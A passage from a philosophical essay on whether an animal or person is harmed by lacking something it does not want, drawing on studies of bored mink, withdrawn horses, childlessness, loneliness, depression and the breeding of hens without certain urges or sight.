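Fraser and Duncan think the public cares most about preventing suffering and gives lower priority to allowing animals normal pleasures. That order seems sensible for a farmer with limited money. But it ranks only how urgent the two are, so someone can accept it and still think that a pig without straw has lost something.

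An animal that goes without every optional pleasure at once may also be in a bad state, most likely boredom, that missing any single pleasure would not cause.

### Boredom in mink

People get bored when they have too little to do or too little variety, and they dislike being bored. *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates* (Meagher, Campbell and Mason, 2017) quotes a psychological definition in which bored people long for activity but don't know what they want. This supports the reply to Schopenhauer that bored people do have an unfulfilled desire, though not for any particular activity.

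An animal that lies still may be bored, apathetic or anhedonic (less able to feel pleasure). *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (Meagher and Mason, 2012) distinguished these states by how animals respond to stimuli. A bored animal should take more interest than usual in everything, even unpleasant things. An apathetic animal should take less interest in everything, and an anhedonic one should lose interest in rewards.

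The researchers tested 29 farmed mink. For about seven months, sixteen had had an ordinary wire cage with a nest box, and the other thirteen had had the same cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys. The researchers presented ten things for five minutes each. Some were probably unpleasant, including a puff of air and a glove that people had used to handle the mink. Some were probably attractive, such as a moving toothbrush to chase. Others, such as a scented candle, had no obvious importance to a mink.

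The mink from the plainer cages touched all three kinds of things sooner. They also spent longer touching and looking at them, though these differences were clear only for the unimportant things. They ate more treats, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They ate no more ordinary food and showed no more fear than the other mink, so neither hunger nor fear explains the difference. Meagher and Mason concluded that these mink behaved as bored animals would be expected to, and had not become apathetic or lost their capacity for pleasure.

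To avoid mistaking rest for apathy, the researchers postponed a test if a mink was asleep and did not wake when someone tapped on its cage. They discarded a result if the mink slept for more than three minutes of the five-minute test. They also recorded how often each mink lay still with its eyes open in its home cage. On some measures, mink that did this more often showed more interest in the things presented to them, which raised the hope that farmers could spot boredom just by looking.

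Later work did not support that hope. Meagher and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 males and again found that those without enrichment spent longer touching the things, though they were no quicker to do so and ate no more treats. Lying awake was associated with greater interest on only some measures, and mostly among the enriched mink. In *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021) then combined the data from 79 mink and found no significant link between lying awake and interest. An observer who sees a mink lying awake cannot tell from this whether it is bored.

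Polanco and colleagues also tested 30 male mink before and after moving half of them to enriched cages. After a median of six days, the mink that had moved spent less time touching the objects. So the heightened interest seems to be a temporary effect of dull housing, not a lasting trait of mink raised in it.

It is harder to show that the mink felt bad. A candle may be more interesting to an animal that has seen little all week, even if the week was not unpleasant. *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* argues that preferring one option does not imply finding the other unpleasant, since someone may prefer a house at 17°C without finding 21°C unpleasant. Similarly, a mink may prefer variety without finding monotony unpleasant.

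The same paper suggests a way to tell the difference: an unpleasant state makes us want to be rid of the state itself. Ali might want to leave a party to read her book, while Beckett wants to leave to escape his social anxiety. A pill for anxiety might satisfy Beckett but would not help Ali. If monotony feels bad to a mink, the mink should welcome anything that ends the feeling, perhaps even a sedative, whereas a mink that just likes new things should be satisfied only by new things. The mink experiments did not test this. The best evidence that the plainer cages feel bad is that mink in them also show more physiological stress than mink in enriched cages.

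Little research has been done on other species. *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* attributes this to a long habit of dismissing animal boredom as trivial.

### Withdrawn horses

Unlike the mink, some riding horses seem apathetic. In *Towards an Ethological Animal Model of Depression?*, Fureix, Jego and colleagues (2012) watched 59 horses at three French riding schools, observing each in its box for a total of half an hour over six sessions. Each horse lived alone in a box three metres square and worked in lessons for 4 to 12 hours a week.

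Fourteen horses, or 24%, stood at least once in an odd posture that the researchers called withdrawn. They stretched their necks out level with their backs, kept their eyes open, and did not move their heads or ears or shift their gaze for between 17 and 97 seconds. A resting horse has a lower, rounder neck and at least partly closed eyes, and it usually takes the weight off one leg. A horse that is watching something holds its neck higher.

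The posture separates these horses from resting ones, but apathy also requires a lack of interest. To test the horses' interest, an experimenter appeared suddenly at the door of each box on five occasions while the horse was eating. Withdrawn horses ignored her significantly more often than the others did, though the typical withdrawn horse ignored her only once. The researchers also touched the horses with fine nylon threads to see whether their skin twitched as it does when a fly lands. Half of the withdrawn horses were highly responsive, compared with 32 of the other 45.

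The touch result is weaker than it looks because Fureix and colleagues compared each group with an even split instead of comparing the groups with each other. When the counts are compared directly, the difference could well be due to chance. The same is true of their finding that withdrawn horses reacted more strongly to a strange object in a familiar arena (36% of them did, compared with 24% of the others).

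The causes are also unclear. All the withdrawn horses were French Saddlebreds, and all but one came from the same school, which had most of the Saddlebreds, so breed, management or both might be responsible. Fureix and colleagues also say that the posture may indicate chronic pain, so some of these horses may have been sore, whether or not they were also apathetic.

In *Investigating anhedonia in a non-conventional species*, Fureix, Beaulieu and colleagues later tested 20 horses from a single school for a loss of pleasure. They hung flavoured sugar blocks in the horses' stalls and weighed the blocks over 30 hours, repeating this with three flavours. The horses that spent the most time withdrawn ate the least sugar (p = 0.04). Some horses might have eaten less because they had small appetites or distrusted new food, so the researchers also measured how much hay each horse ate and how long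 it took to start a strangely scented meal. After they allowed for both, the link was slightly weaker and no longer quite met the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056).

Even a firm result would not show whether the horses had stopped enjoying sugar or still liked it but lacked the motivation to lick the block. *Recognising depression in non-human primates* distinguishes not enjoying a reward from not being motivated to pursue it, and notes that researchers dispute the use of sugar as a measure.

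If these horses are in something like a depressed state, they are a problem for anyone who infers well-being from a lack of wants. A horse that has stopped wanting things could meet half of Dawkins's standard, that animals have what they want, because something is wrong with it. The standard would then identify the problem only if the other half, the check on the horse's health, detected it. Gloor replies that depressed people still want to feel different. The same may be true of such a horse, but nobody has a test for that desire in horses.

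### Wanting without trying

An animal may also want something badly and make no attempt to get it. In a series of experiments, Martin Seligman and his colleagues gave electric shocks to dogs. Some could stop the shocks by pressing a lever, and others could not. The researchers later shocked the dogs in an enclosure they could escape by jumping out. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks soon learned to jump out, but the others lay down and whimpered.

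These dogs surely minded the shocks. *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* points out that they escaped once an experimenter had moved their legs to show them how. They probably wanted to get away all along but did not know that they could.

The dogs were physically able to jump, but broiler chickens, which farmers raise for meat, may lack the ability as well as the desire. Breeders have selected them for rapid growth, and many become so heavy that walking is difficult or painful. A broiler that sits by its feeder and never uses a perch may have no interest in perching, or may be unable to reach one. An ordinary demand test won't distinguish these explanations, because a lame bird may find any effort too much.

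To separate them, researchers have to vary how much a bird wants something independently of how easily it can move. They could put food at the end of a short runway and test light and heavy birds after a few hours without food and again after a day. If hunger made the light birds hurry but hardly changed the pace of the heavy ones, weight would be the likely obstacle, since a day without food should make any bird want to eat. They could also give lame birds a painkiller. If a bird then walked over to a perch it had always ignored, that would suggest it had wanted to reach the perch all along, although the drug might have revived an interest that pain had suppressed.

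If a broiler wants to perch and can't, it is like hen A, even though it looks like hen B. Its body prevents it from perching, as the cage prevents hen A from nesting. A perch would not be enough, but breeding birds that can walk would be one remedy.

### Bones that weaken without use

Some harms of confinement do not depend on what the animal wants. Bones stay strong partly through use, and a hen in a small cage has little chance to walk, jump or flap her wings. Laying eggs weakens her bones further, because she draws calcium from them to make the shells. Her bones may become fragile enough to break when someone lifts her out of the cage.

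Suppose that Hen B never wanted to run or fly. Her bones weaken anyway, so her case is like that of the bedridden man who never wanted to exercise. When a bone breaks, her inability to exercise has caused her pain, even though she never wanted to exercise. Being unable to do what one does not want to do can therefore lead to misery. She needs room to move as much as any other hen, even though she has no use for a nest.

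### Counting the absence of good experience

The Five Freedoms barely cover a healthy animal that feels neither good nor bad. Research on positive welfare tries to fill this gap by studying what good experiences an animal has. *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* (2016) argues that relieving hunger, thirst or pain does not by itself produce a positive experience. Animals need these feelings to survive, so a keeper cannot eliminate them permanently and can only keep them at a tolerable level. An animal whose keeper does this well may still have nothing to enjoy.

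The paper treats boredom, loneliness and helplessness differently, because they reflect an animal's surroundings. Pleasure, interest and a sense of control can often replace them if the animal has good company, space and things to do. The paper recommends that welfare codes require opportunities for animals to do what they find rewarding, so that their lives can be worth living. On this approach, the pig without straw does not have a good life, even if it isn't suffering.

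The recommendation is for behaviour that the animals themselves find rewarding, so it gives a reason to find out what else hen B might enjoy rather than to provide her with a nest box. According to the paper, animals in poor conditions are also less inclined to use such opportunities.

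## People who lack the same thing with and without wanting it

Mink cannot say whether monotony feels bad to them, but people can report how they feel. People can also lack the same thing while having different attitudes to it. For example, two women of sixty may both be childless, though one always wanted children and the other never did. Comparing them is like comparing hen A with hen B, or Heathwood's two cloudy days.

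Researchers can't assign wants to people at random, so the women may also differ in income, health or religion. Even a perfect comparison would measure only people's feelings and health. If the neighbour rates her life at eight out of ten, that is good evidence that she is not miserable, but it does not show whether she would have had a better life as a mother who loved her children. A perfectionist could accept her score and still say she has a loss she does not feel, and a larger survey would not settle that dispute.

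### Childlessness

*How a Mismatch Between Actual and Desired Fertility Relates to Well-Being*, by Buchinger, Krämer and colleagues (2026), uses a survey of 23,843 adults in Germany, aged 18 to 100. Participants gave the number of children they would ideally have if there were no obstacles, and the researchers compared this with the number they had (Dolan, 2026, *Not having children isn't linked to lower happiness*). People without children counted as childfree if they wanted none, and as involuntarily childless otherwise.

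These two groups reported similar well-being, as did parents who had reached their ideal number of children and parents who had fallen short. Only parents with more children than they wanted were consistently worse off. Their life satisfaction was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, which Buchinger calls meaningful but not dramatic. This fits the view that getting what one is averse to is worse than missing what one is attracted to, although a large family also brings extra work.

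Among people without children, wanting them seemed to make almost no difference. But someone's ideal number of children is a weak measure of what they want now. A student of 22 who would like two children one day counts as involuntarily childless, even if she does not want a child yet. Among people past the usual age for having children, those with fewer than their ideal number did report lower life satisfaction and a worse balance of good and bad feelings. The researchers also adjusted for relationship status, which may have hidden part of the difference, since many people have no children because they have no partner. And because the survey asked about ideals only once, the researchers could not tell whether some unhappy people had changed their ideals to match their mood.

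*Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* treats people who are not yet parents as a separate group, which avoids the problem of the student. Childless people scored 0.20 points lower on life satisfaction than childfree people, who averaged about 4. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 944 participants and a standard error of 0.19, the survey could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

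A better approach would be to ask people what they want when they are young and then follow them. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Long-term psychological study* describes research in which Buchinger and colleagues followed 562 Germans for an average of 25 years. Half became parents, and the researchers compared them with childless people who had been similar in health, work and finances before the parents had their first child. Both groups were equally satisfied with their lives up to retirement age. But childless women who had seen motherhood as a central goal in young adulthood had poorer mental health through most of their lives than childless women who had not. The researchers found no comparable effect in men.

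This is the closest human match to hens A and B, and it offers modest evidence that wanting something you can't have is worse than not wanting it. Only half the participants were childless, and only some of those were women. Women who considered motherhood essential may also have had families who kept asking about grandchildren.

Studies of fertility treatment have clearer results, but they compare hen A with hen C, since everyone who seeks treatment wants a child. NBER's *Effects of Insurance Coverage on Infertility Treatments, Childbearing, and Wellbeing* (2024) summarises a study of Swedish records. Women whose first conception after starting treatment ended in miscarriage or stillbirth were 4 percentage points more likely to buy drugs for anxiety or depression than women whose first conception led to a live birth. The gap reached about 7.5 points for women who still had no child after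 five years. Losing a pregnancy is also a bereavement, so the unfulfilled desire for a child may not explain the whole gap.

*Career, Family, and IVF* (Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad, 2025) used records covering the whole population of Australia to compare women who were still childless five years after starting in-vitro fertilisation with women who had conceived. Childlessness harmed the women's mental health for up to five years, judging by their prescriptions and use of mental health services.

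However, having the child she wanted may not make a mother much more satisfied. *The Wished-For Children* (Huebener and Odermatt, 2025) compared Germans who had children after fertility treatment with others who had treatment but no child. Parenthood raised women's life satisfaction only in the first year, while men's gains lasted longer. The women also did more housework and were more likely to think the division of work unfair. A mother may therefore be no more satisfied than a woman who went without a child, because getting what she wanted also brought things she did not want. The Swedish and Australian studies measured treatment for mental distress, which can differ between groups of women even if their average life satisfaction is similar.

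None of these studies measures how much of childless people's distress comes from wanting children. To calculate that, researchers would need to score parents, childfree people and involuntarily childless people on the same scale. If these groups averaged 8, 7.8 and 7, wanting children would account for at most 0.8 of the one-point gap between parents and the involuntarily childless. In the large German survey, there was almost no gap, except among older people.

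The rest of such a gap could come from how other people treat the childless. *Childlessness and Subjective Well-Being in 88 Countries* (Teerawichitchainan, Mair and Sugimori, 2024) covers 63,067 people aged 45 and over. Childless people reported lower well-being overall, but the difference varied between countries. The researchers had expected it to be larger where childlessness carries more stigma. A woman who never wanted children can still suffer from having none if her neighbours despise her for it.

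### Single people

Rauer, Kelle and Huxhold (2025), in *The Complexity of Singlehood*, studied single people in the German Ageing Survey, which follows a representative sample of Germans aged 40 to 85. Those who wanted a partner were less satisfied with being single. Women and older people were less likely to want one, but wanting one was linked to dissatisfaction about as strongly for them as for men and younger people.

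This result is close to being true by definition. *Why Do You Want a Romantic Relationship?* measured desire for a partner with statements such as "My ideal right now is to be in a romantic relationship". Someone who strongly agrees with that has more or less said that she is dissatisfied with being single. General well-being is a more informative measure, and *Sisters Are Doin' It for Themselves* reports that earlier research found it was also lower among singles who strongly want a partner. The direction of cause is uncertain, since an unhappy person may want a partner partly in the hope of feeling better.

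In the Michigan survey, single people scored 0.78 points lower on life satisfaction than people with partners, after adjustment for age, education and other differences. That is nearly four times the gap between the childless and the childfree. But the comparison does not separate people who are single by choice from those who are not, so it cannot show how much of the gap is due to wanting a partner.

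Singles also face prejudice, and *Today's Adolescents Are More Satisfied With Being Single* notes that people tend to become more dissatisfied with single life the longer it lasts. If the fox's solution were common, we might expect them to become less dissatisfied, because those who could not find a partner would gradually stop wanting one. Some no doubt do, but the average may hide people who are content to be single because it also includes many who are not.

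### Letting go of a goal

A childless woman and her childfree neighbour may differ in many ways besides what they want, so another approach is to look at people who wanted something, found they could not have it, and gave it up. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguish giving up an unattainable goal from taking up a new one. An injured runner, for example, might stop trying to return to competition, and might also take up coaching. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* explains that, on Wrosch's account, giving up spares people further failure and frees their time and energy, while a new goal gives their lives meaning.

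*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 235 studies. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

| | Distress, such as anxiety and depression | Well-being, such as life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a goal | −0.12 | −0.03 (not significant) |
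| Taking up a new goal | −0.21 | 0.26 |

People who give up unattainable goals are slightly less distressed, but they do not report more well-being. People who take up new goals are less distressed and report more well-being. Dropping a goal by itself therefore seems to help a little, but only by relieving distress. These effects are small. The correlation between giving up goals and distress is −0.12, which means that differences in giving up goals account for between 1% and 2% of the differences in distress.

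An earlier meta-analysis, *You have to let go sometimes*, found the same general pattern. Giving up goals predicted fewer bad feelings and a better quality of life. Taking up new goals also predicted more good feelings, and its effects were generally stronger.

We would expect these results if giving up a goal turns someone like hen A into someone like hen B, with hen B at zero and hen C above it. They suggest that wanting less is not enough to make people happy. The injured runner will probably feel better when she stops trying to compete, and better still if she finds something else to do. The results do not refute antifrustrationism, which concerns how good it is to have a satisfied preference, not how it feels.

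Most of these studies used questionnaires about how easily people generally give up goals or find new ones, so they did not observe anyone losing a particular want. Optimism may explain part of the benefit of new goals, since optimists are more likely to take them up (correlation 0.41) and probably feel better anyway. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. Riddell and colleagues found that the main results held in those studies alone, but still rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because researchers may not have published disappointing results.

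Taking up a new goal can also be another way to reach an old one. If a woman who cannot conceive adopts a child, she has not stopped wanting to be a parent, so her later happiness is not evidence that people do well when their desires disappear.

Giving up a goal may also be harder when other people expect someone to keep trying. Buchinger suggests that how easily people let go of the goal of parenthood depends partly on social norms and on whether they have other attractive and accepted ways to live. This could explain why early goals mattered for the mental health of childless women but not childless men.

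### Living with a disability

The "hedonic treadmill" is the theory that people return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. People who discuss it often cite Philip Brickman's study of lottery winners and people with spinal cord injuries. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* explains that most evidence for adaptation comes from studies of one kind of event at one time. Richard Lucas writes that "adaptation is not inevitable", and later research by him and others found that happiness can change a great deal and stay changed.

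Following people as they become disabled is more informative. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) did this in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* with more than 3,500 Europeans who began to have trouble with at least one everyday activity, such as dressing or bathing. Their mood, life satisfaction and broader sense of living well all declined substantially when the trouble began. Illness may have caused part of the decline by making people tired or sore as well as disabled.

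That decline does not mean that disabled people are generally miserable. Puvill, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2019), in *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction*, studied 66,561 older Europeans. Those with a disability were less satisfied with their lives on average, but their satisfaction varied widely, so disability alone did not predict very well how satisfied someone was.

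*Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities*, a study of people who lived alone, gives some idea of why people differ. Those who accepted their disability were more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction also depended on their health, money worries, contact with people close to them, and whether they had the help they needed with everyday tasks. This suggests that adapting to a disability tends not to stop people minding these other problems. A woman may come to accept that she cannot walk, but she will still mind if nobody helps her out of bed. However, the researchers surveyed people only once, and people who are already satisfied may find acceptance easier.

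People sometimes adapt to a disability without losing a want. A man who can no longer walk might lose interest in hiking, which would make him like hen B in that respect. Or he might get a wheelchair and keep visiting his friends, so that he still gets what he wants in another way. Studies that measure only disability and satisfaction cannot distinguish these cases. As Barnes argued, they also cannot show that contented disabled people are making the best of something bad.

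### Isolation without loneliness

Social isolation means having little contact with other people, and loneliness is the feeling of having too little. A recluse who is isolated but not lonely lacks company without minding. If isolation shortened only the lives of lonely people, it would not shorten the recluse's life.

In 2013, Andrew Steptoe and colleagues reported that isolation predicted earlier death among older people in England even after they took loneliness into account. Several later studies have found the same. *The unique and synergistic effects of social isolation and loneliness* covers 20 years of deaths among older men and women. Before adjustment, having no partner raised the risk of death by 40% for women and 46% for men. Having little contact with one's children also raised the risk. Both links remained after adjustment for loneliness and then for health, income and education,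 but the link between loneliness and death disappeared after the second adjustment.

*Association of loneliness and social isolation with all-cause mortality* found that, after adjustment, isolated older Mexicans had 30% higher odds of dying, while loneliness made no clear difference. *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality* (Løvsletten and Brenn, 2024) also linked isolation to mortality, in a group that included younger adults. It followed 17,796 Norwegians who were between 25 and 69 in the mid-1990s. By November 2023, the risk of death was 37% higher for the most isolated women than for the least isolated, and 41% higher for the most isolated men.

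The most direct evidence about the recluse comes from cancer survivors. *Social isolation and loneliness and mortality among cancer survivors* reports 5,945 deaths among about 32,500 people over a typical follow-up of nearly 16 years. Highly isolated people had a 56% higher risk of death, or 21% higher after adjustment for wealth, habits and health. The link was about as strong whether or not they were lonely.

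Loneliness may still be dangerous. *Predictive role of loneliness on mortality before the age 85 years* followed 6,392 Americans for ten years and found that severe loneliness was associated with a 36% higher risk of death after adjustment for health and lifestyle. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared patients with a recorded diagnosis of loneliness to similar patients without one. The diagnosed patients had a 52% higher risk of death over one year and a 29% higher risk over five. Adjusting for health may also hide some of the harm, because if loneliness kills people by making them ill, comparing only people who are equally ill would miss those deaths.

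The main reason to doubt that isolation shortens lives is that sick people may see fewer friends because they are sick. Adjusting for health reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because nobody can measure health perfectly. Still, isolation could plausibly shorten the life of a recluse who enjoys it, since there may be nobody to call an ambulance if he has a stroke at home. He would then be like the hen whose bones weaken because she cannot exercise, whether or not she wants to.

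As with the bedridden man, a defender of the chicken argument can point to another unfulfilled desire, since the recluse wants to go on living. But the recluse still loses years of life because he lacks company he does not want.

### Depression

Low mood and a loss of interest or pleasure are two of the main symptoms of depression. A depressed woman may no longer want to see her friends, cook or go for walks, and she may feel dreadful. Being unable to leave the house would not stop her from doing anything she currently wants to do. But we should not conclude from this that she is content, just as we should not conclude it about a withdrawn horse.

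She probably still wants some things, above all to stop feeling as she does, which is Gloor's reply to cases like hers. This is easier to check in people than in horses because we can ask them, but we have to ask both what they hope for and what they want to avoid. In *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression*, Dickson, Moberly and colleagues (2016) asked 42 depressed patients and 51 other adults for goals they hoped to achieve, such as improving a marathon time, and for things they wanted to avoid, such as getting upset over little things. Someone who had lost every goal of the first kind could still have plenty of the second.

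People who give up unattainable goals more easily have slightly fewer symptoms of depression. People with depression also stop wanting things, but they can lose interest even in friends and food that are readily available, whereas someone who stops pursuing an unattainable goal can still care about other things. Some psychologists have suggested that depression helps people abandon hopeless goals, but Riddell and colleagues did not find enough evidence that people's moods affect whether they give goals up.

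Depression shows that a person can want very little and feel terrible. It doesn't show that losing desires makes people miserable, since whatever causes the low mood may also cause the loss of interest. Hen B lacks only the urge to nest and may be as eager as any hen for food, dust baths and company, so depression gives us little reason to worry about her. We would have more reason to worry about a hen that had lost interest in all of these.

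## Making a mind that lacks the want: bred animals and designed servants

People may lose a want through age, illness or resignation, or may never have had it. Breeders can also produce an animal that lacks one, because the strength of an animal's drives depends partly on its genes. Breeding repeatedly from the hens that care least about nesting might eventually produce birds like hen B. Philosophers use the term "disenhancement" for breeding or engineering an animal to lack a capacity or urge so that it suffers less in the conditions where people will keep it. Some think disenhancement could improve the lives of farm animals, and others think it would be wrong even if it did.

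### Rollin on telos

Bernard Rollin agreed with Hauskeller that an animal's telos matters, but did not think changing it was wrong in itself. *Animal Pain* (Rollin, 2011) defines telos as the set of traits and powers that make an animal what it is, such as the "pigness" of a pig. A pig's nature includes rooting and building nests, so a farmer who prevents this harms the pig even if it feels no physical pain. Rollin also mentions a report that cattle show more stress when they join a herd of strangers than when someone uses an electric prod on them, which suggests that pain may not be what troubles an animal most.

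Rollin also thinks that we have duties to a being only because what we do matters to it. Nobody wrongs a table by breaking it, since nothing matters to a table. Together, these claims lead to a case for removing some urges:

1. We harm an animal when we fail to meet a need that comes from its telos.
2. The telos that counts is the animal's own, not that of its ancestors.
3. Hen A has the urge to nest, so a bare cage leaves one of her needs unmet.
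4. Hen B lacks the urge, so the same cage leaves no such need unmet.
5. If farmers will use bare cages whatever happens, it is better that the hens in them are like B than like A.

Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, quote Rollin's summary of his view: "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it." He adds that he would see no moral problem in changing animals' natures if that could make them happier, unless it harmed other animals, people or the environment.

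Rollin's principle of conservation of welfare limits such changes by requiring that genetically altered animals be no worse off than the stock they came from. Researchers who engineer mice to develop a painful disease would violate it unless they also changed the mice so that the disease did not make them suffer.

Whether hen B meets this standard depends on how the parent stock lives. If her parents were like hen A, she is better off than they were. If they were like hen C and enjoyed their nests, she has lost a pleasure, and Rollin counts pleasure among the things that matter to animals. So his principle does not justify replacing contented hens with hens like B just to save money on nest boxes. It justifies removing an urge only where the farmer is not going to satisfy it, and the farmer could usually choose to satisfy it.

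### The blind hens

The example philosophers discuss most involves removing sight rather than an urge. Hens in large flocks sometimes pull out one another's feathers, and may kill and eat one another. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared sighted hens with hens that a natural mutation had made blind from hatching, when both were 20 to 28 weeks old. The blind hens laid more eggs, ate less, and had less damage to their feathers and combs. Physiological measures did not show that either group was more stressed. Blind birds had poor fertility, partly because the males had trouble mating, but Ali and Cheng thought blind hens might suffer less stress overall and be useful to egg farmers.

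Sandøe and colleagues report two later studies with less encouraging results. One followed chicks with a different mutation that makes them blind from hatching. The other, unpublished at the time, compared these birds with sighted ones and with a line that can see at first but goes blind before adulthood.

Chickens normally stay close together and tend to feed and rest at the same time. The blind birds did less of both. Sandøe and colleagues think it very unlikely that blindness had removed their interest in company. More probably, like hen A, they still wanted it and had trouble getting it.

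Blind hens also pecked less at their surroundings. Sighted adults spent 21.2% of their time doing this, compared with 13.6% for hens that had gone blind later and 8.2% for those blind from hatching. The blind hens may not have suffered from pecking less, but they may have missed a pleasure. More worryingly, blind birds walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into things. Blind chicks struggled to find food and weighed less from the age of two weeks. In one of the studies, nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died in their first two weeks, compared with 4% of the sighted chicks.

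The 1985 results may differ because the sighted hens in that study seem to have suffered badly from pecking, which made the blind hens look well off by comparison. Sighted birds in the later studies were doing better. The mutations may also do more than remove sight, since one enlarges the eyes. The later results still count strongly against blindness as a remedy, because a chick that cannot find its food will do badly whether or not other birds peck it.

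### Thompson's puzzle

If a healthier line of blind hens had better lives than sighted hens on the same farms, a hedonist would have a reason to breed them, and Rollin would have no objection. A defender of animal rights would object to the farms, but not especially to the blindness. Yet most people find the idea of breeding blind hens repellent. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson called this a conundrum, because he found the arguments for such breeding strong and the arguments behind people's revulsion weak.

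The animal welfare scientist John Webster takes the revulsion as evidence that welfare isn't all that matters. In his view, a stall that keeps a sow from behaving normally is an insult to her telos, even if nobody can show that it causes her stress. If only welfare mattered, he argues, we would have to approve of breeding blind hens for battery cages.

Sandøe and colleagues reply that someone who cares only about welfare can also object to breeding blind hens. Even if blind hens would be better off than today's hens, breeding them might not be the right choice, because there might be a better option. They compare this with cages that have a perch, a nest and a dust bath, which may be the best housing now available because fewer hens die in them than in barns. These cages could still be the wrong choice if they discouraged people from developing a free-range system with equally few deaths.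 The objection works only if a better solution is likely and blind hens would probably delay it.

The same reply applies to the urge to nest. Farmers would have no reason to install nest boxes for hens that ignored them, so anyone who thinks hen C is better off than hen B has a reason to resist breeding hens like B. Antifrustrationists lack that reason because they rank the two hens equally.

Sandøe and colleagues also draw on R. M. Hare's distinction between everyday moral thinking and critical reflection. The blind hens show why it is sensible in everyday life to distrust quick technical fixes for complicated biological problems, which usually fail. On reflection, though, we have to say what would be wrong with a fix that worked. Sandøe and colleagues would accept one if it improved the animals' welfare, farmers would raise the animals anyway, and no better solution was likely. They think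 anyone who would still object should explain why.

They suggest that a preference-based view might be even more permissive than hedonism. Removing a preference can deprive an animal of the pleasure of satisfying it, which a hedonist counts as a loss. They say there seems to be no loss on a preference view, because no actual preference goes unfulfilled. But this depends on the preference view, since on a symmetrical desire theory hen C ranks above hen B, and so there is a loss.

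Other philosophers look for the fault in the people who do the breeding. Thompson tentatively suggested that disenhancement might show arrogance or coldness. Adam Henschke argued that we have to ask why anyone would disenhance animals, and that industrial farms would do it to make more money while reducing criticism. Marcus Schultz-Bergin's *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* replies that a company's motives need not be those of everyone who works for it. A scientist might want to reduce suffering but have only the options her employer will fund. Her motives may change how we judge her, but they don't affect how well a hen's life goes.

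### Removing sight, pain, consciousness or a desire

Philosophers often use "disenhancement" for very different changes, and not all of them bear on whether a being can be harmed by lacking something it does not want.

| What the breeder removes | What the animal is left with | Is it like hen B? |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Wants that sight helped it satisfy, such as company and food | No, it may be more like hen A |
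| The unpleasantness of pain | Its other wants, and perhaps pains that do not bother it | No, it can still want to nest and be unable to |
| All consciousness | Nothing it can feel or want | No, it is more like a plant |
| The urge to nest | All its other wants and feelings | Yes |

The philosopher Adam Shriver has proposed removing the unpleasantness of pain from farm animals. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains that researchers have disabled genes that seem to make pain unpleasant for mice. The mice apparently still feel pain but do not mind it, much as people with pain asymbolia report. Nobody had tried this in other mammals when Schultz-Bergin wrote in 2014, and he points out that many animals might suffer in failed attempts. Even a successful change might not help hen A, because frustration at a blocked urge is not a physical pain.

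Removing consciousness removes any chance of misery. Some philosophers have imagined "football birds", headless organisms that receive food through tubes and lay eggs. A football bird would have no unfulfilled desires, but it would have no welfare either. Callicles' remark about stones applies here, since wanting nothing does not make something well off. Anyone disturbed by football birds is reacting to something quite different from a lively hen that isn't interested in nests.

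A breeder can test the argument about the chicken directly only by removing a single desire, and the result is clear only if nothing else changes. That is hard with real animals because one gene or hormone may affect many things.

### Hens that do not sit on their eggs

Breeders have nearly rid laying hens of the urge to sit on their eggs. A hen that goes broody stops laying and sits on her eggs for most of the day for about three weeks, until they hatch. She eats little and usually loses weight. Egg farmers want her to keep laying, so for many generations breeders have favoured hens that seldom go broody. White Leghorns and the commercial hens descended from them rarely do, and incubators hatch the chicks instead.

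Experiments with nest boxes show that selection against broodiness has not removed the urge to nest. A commercial hen may therefore be like hen A when it comes to nesting but like hen B when it comes to sitting on eggs.

There is little direct evidence about how losing broodiness has affected hens' welfare. The most obvious benefit is that a caged hen does not want to sit on eggs that have rolled away down a sloping floor. A hen that never goes broody also avoids being "broken", which farmers used to do by shutting a broody hen in a coop with a wire or slatted floor until she gave up.

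Losing broodiness may also have drawbacks for a hen. A break from laying gives her a chance to rebuild some of the bone she loses making eggshells, and a hen that never goes broody has one less natural reason for such a break. Breeders have also selected these hens for laying more eggs in general, so it would be hard to work out how much of their bone weakness comes from the loss of broodiness. But any such harm would come from weaker bones, not from an unfulfilled desire to sit on eggs.

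A perfectionist may say that a hen without the urge to sit on eggs has also lost the good of raising chicks. For a hedonist, the loss depends on whether hens enjoy sitting on eggs and looking after chicks. If they do, a hen without the urge misses that pleasure, but so does a hen with the urge if the farmer takes her eggs.

Few people seem to be repelled by a Leghorn that doesn't sit on her eggs, perhaps because they have never thought about it, or because the change is old and gradual. But people may also be repelled by the blind hens because of the blindness itself. If so, their reaction to those hens is weak evidence that removing a desire is bad for an animal.

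### An animal that would not otherwise have existed

The breeder may have another defence. The counterfactual account of harm compares how hen B fares with how she would otherwise have fared, which assumes that she would have existed in any case. But if breeders produced her by choosing which birds to mate, then without their choices a different egg and sperm would probably have produced a different hen.

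Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and usually explain it with a human example. A woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who will be healthy. It seems she should wait. But if she does not, her child cannot complain that he is worse off, because he would never have existed if she had waited.

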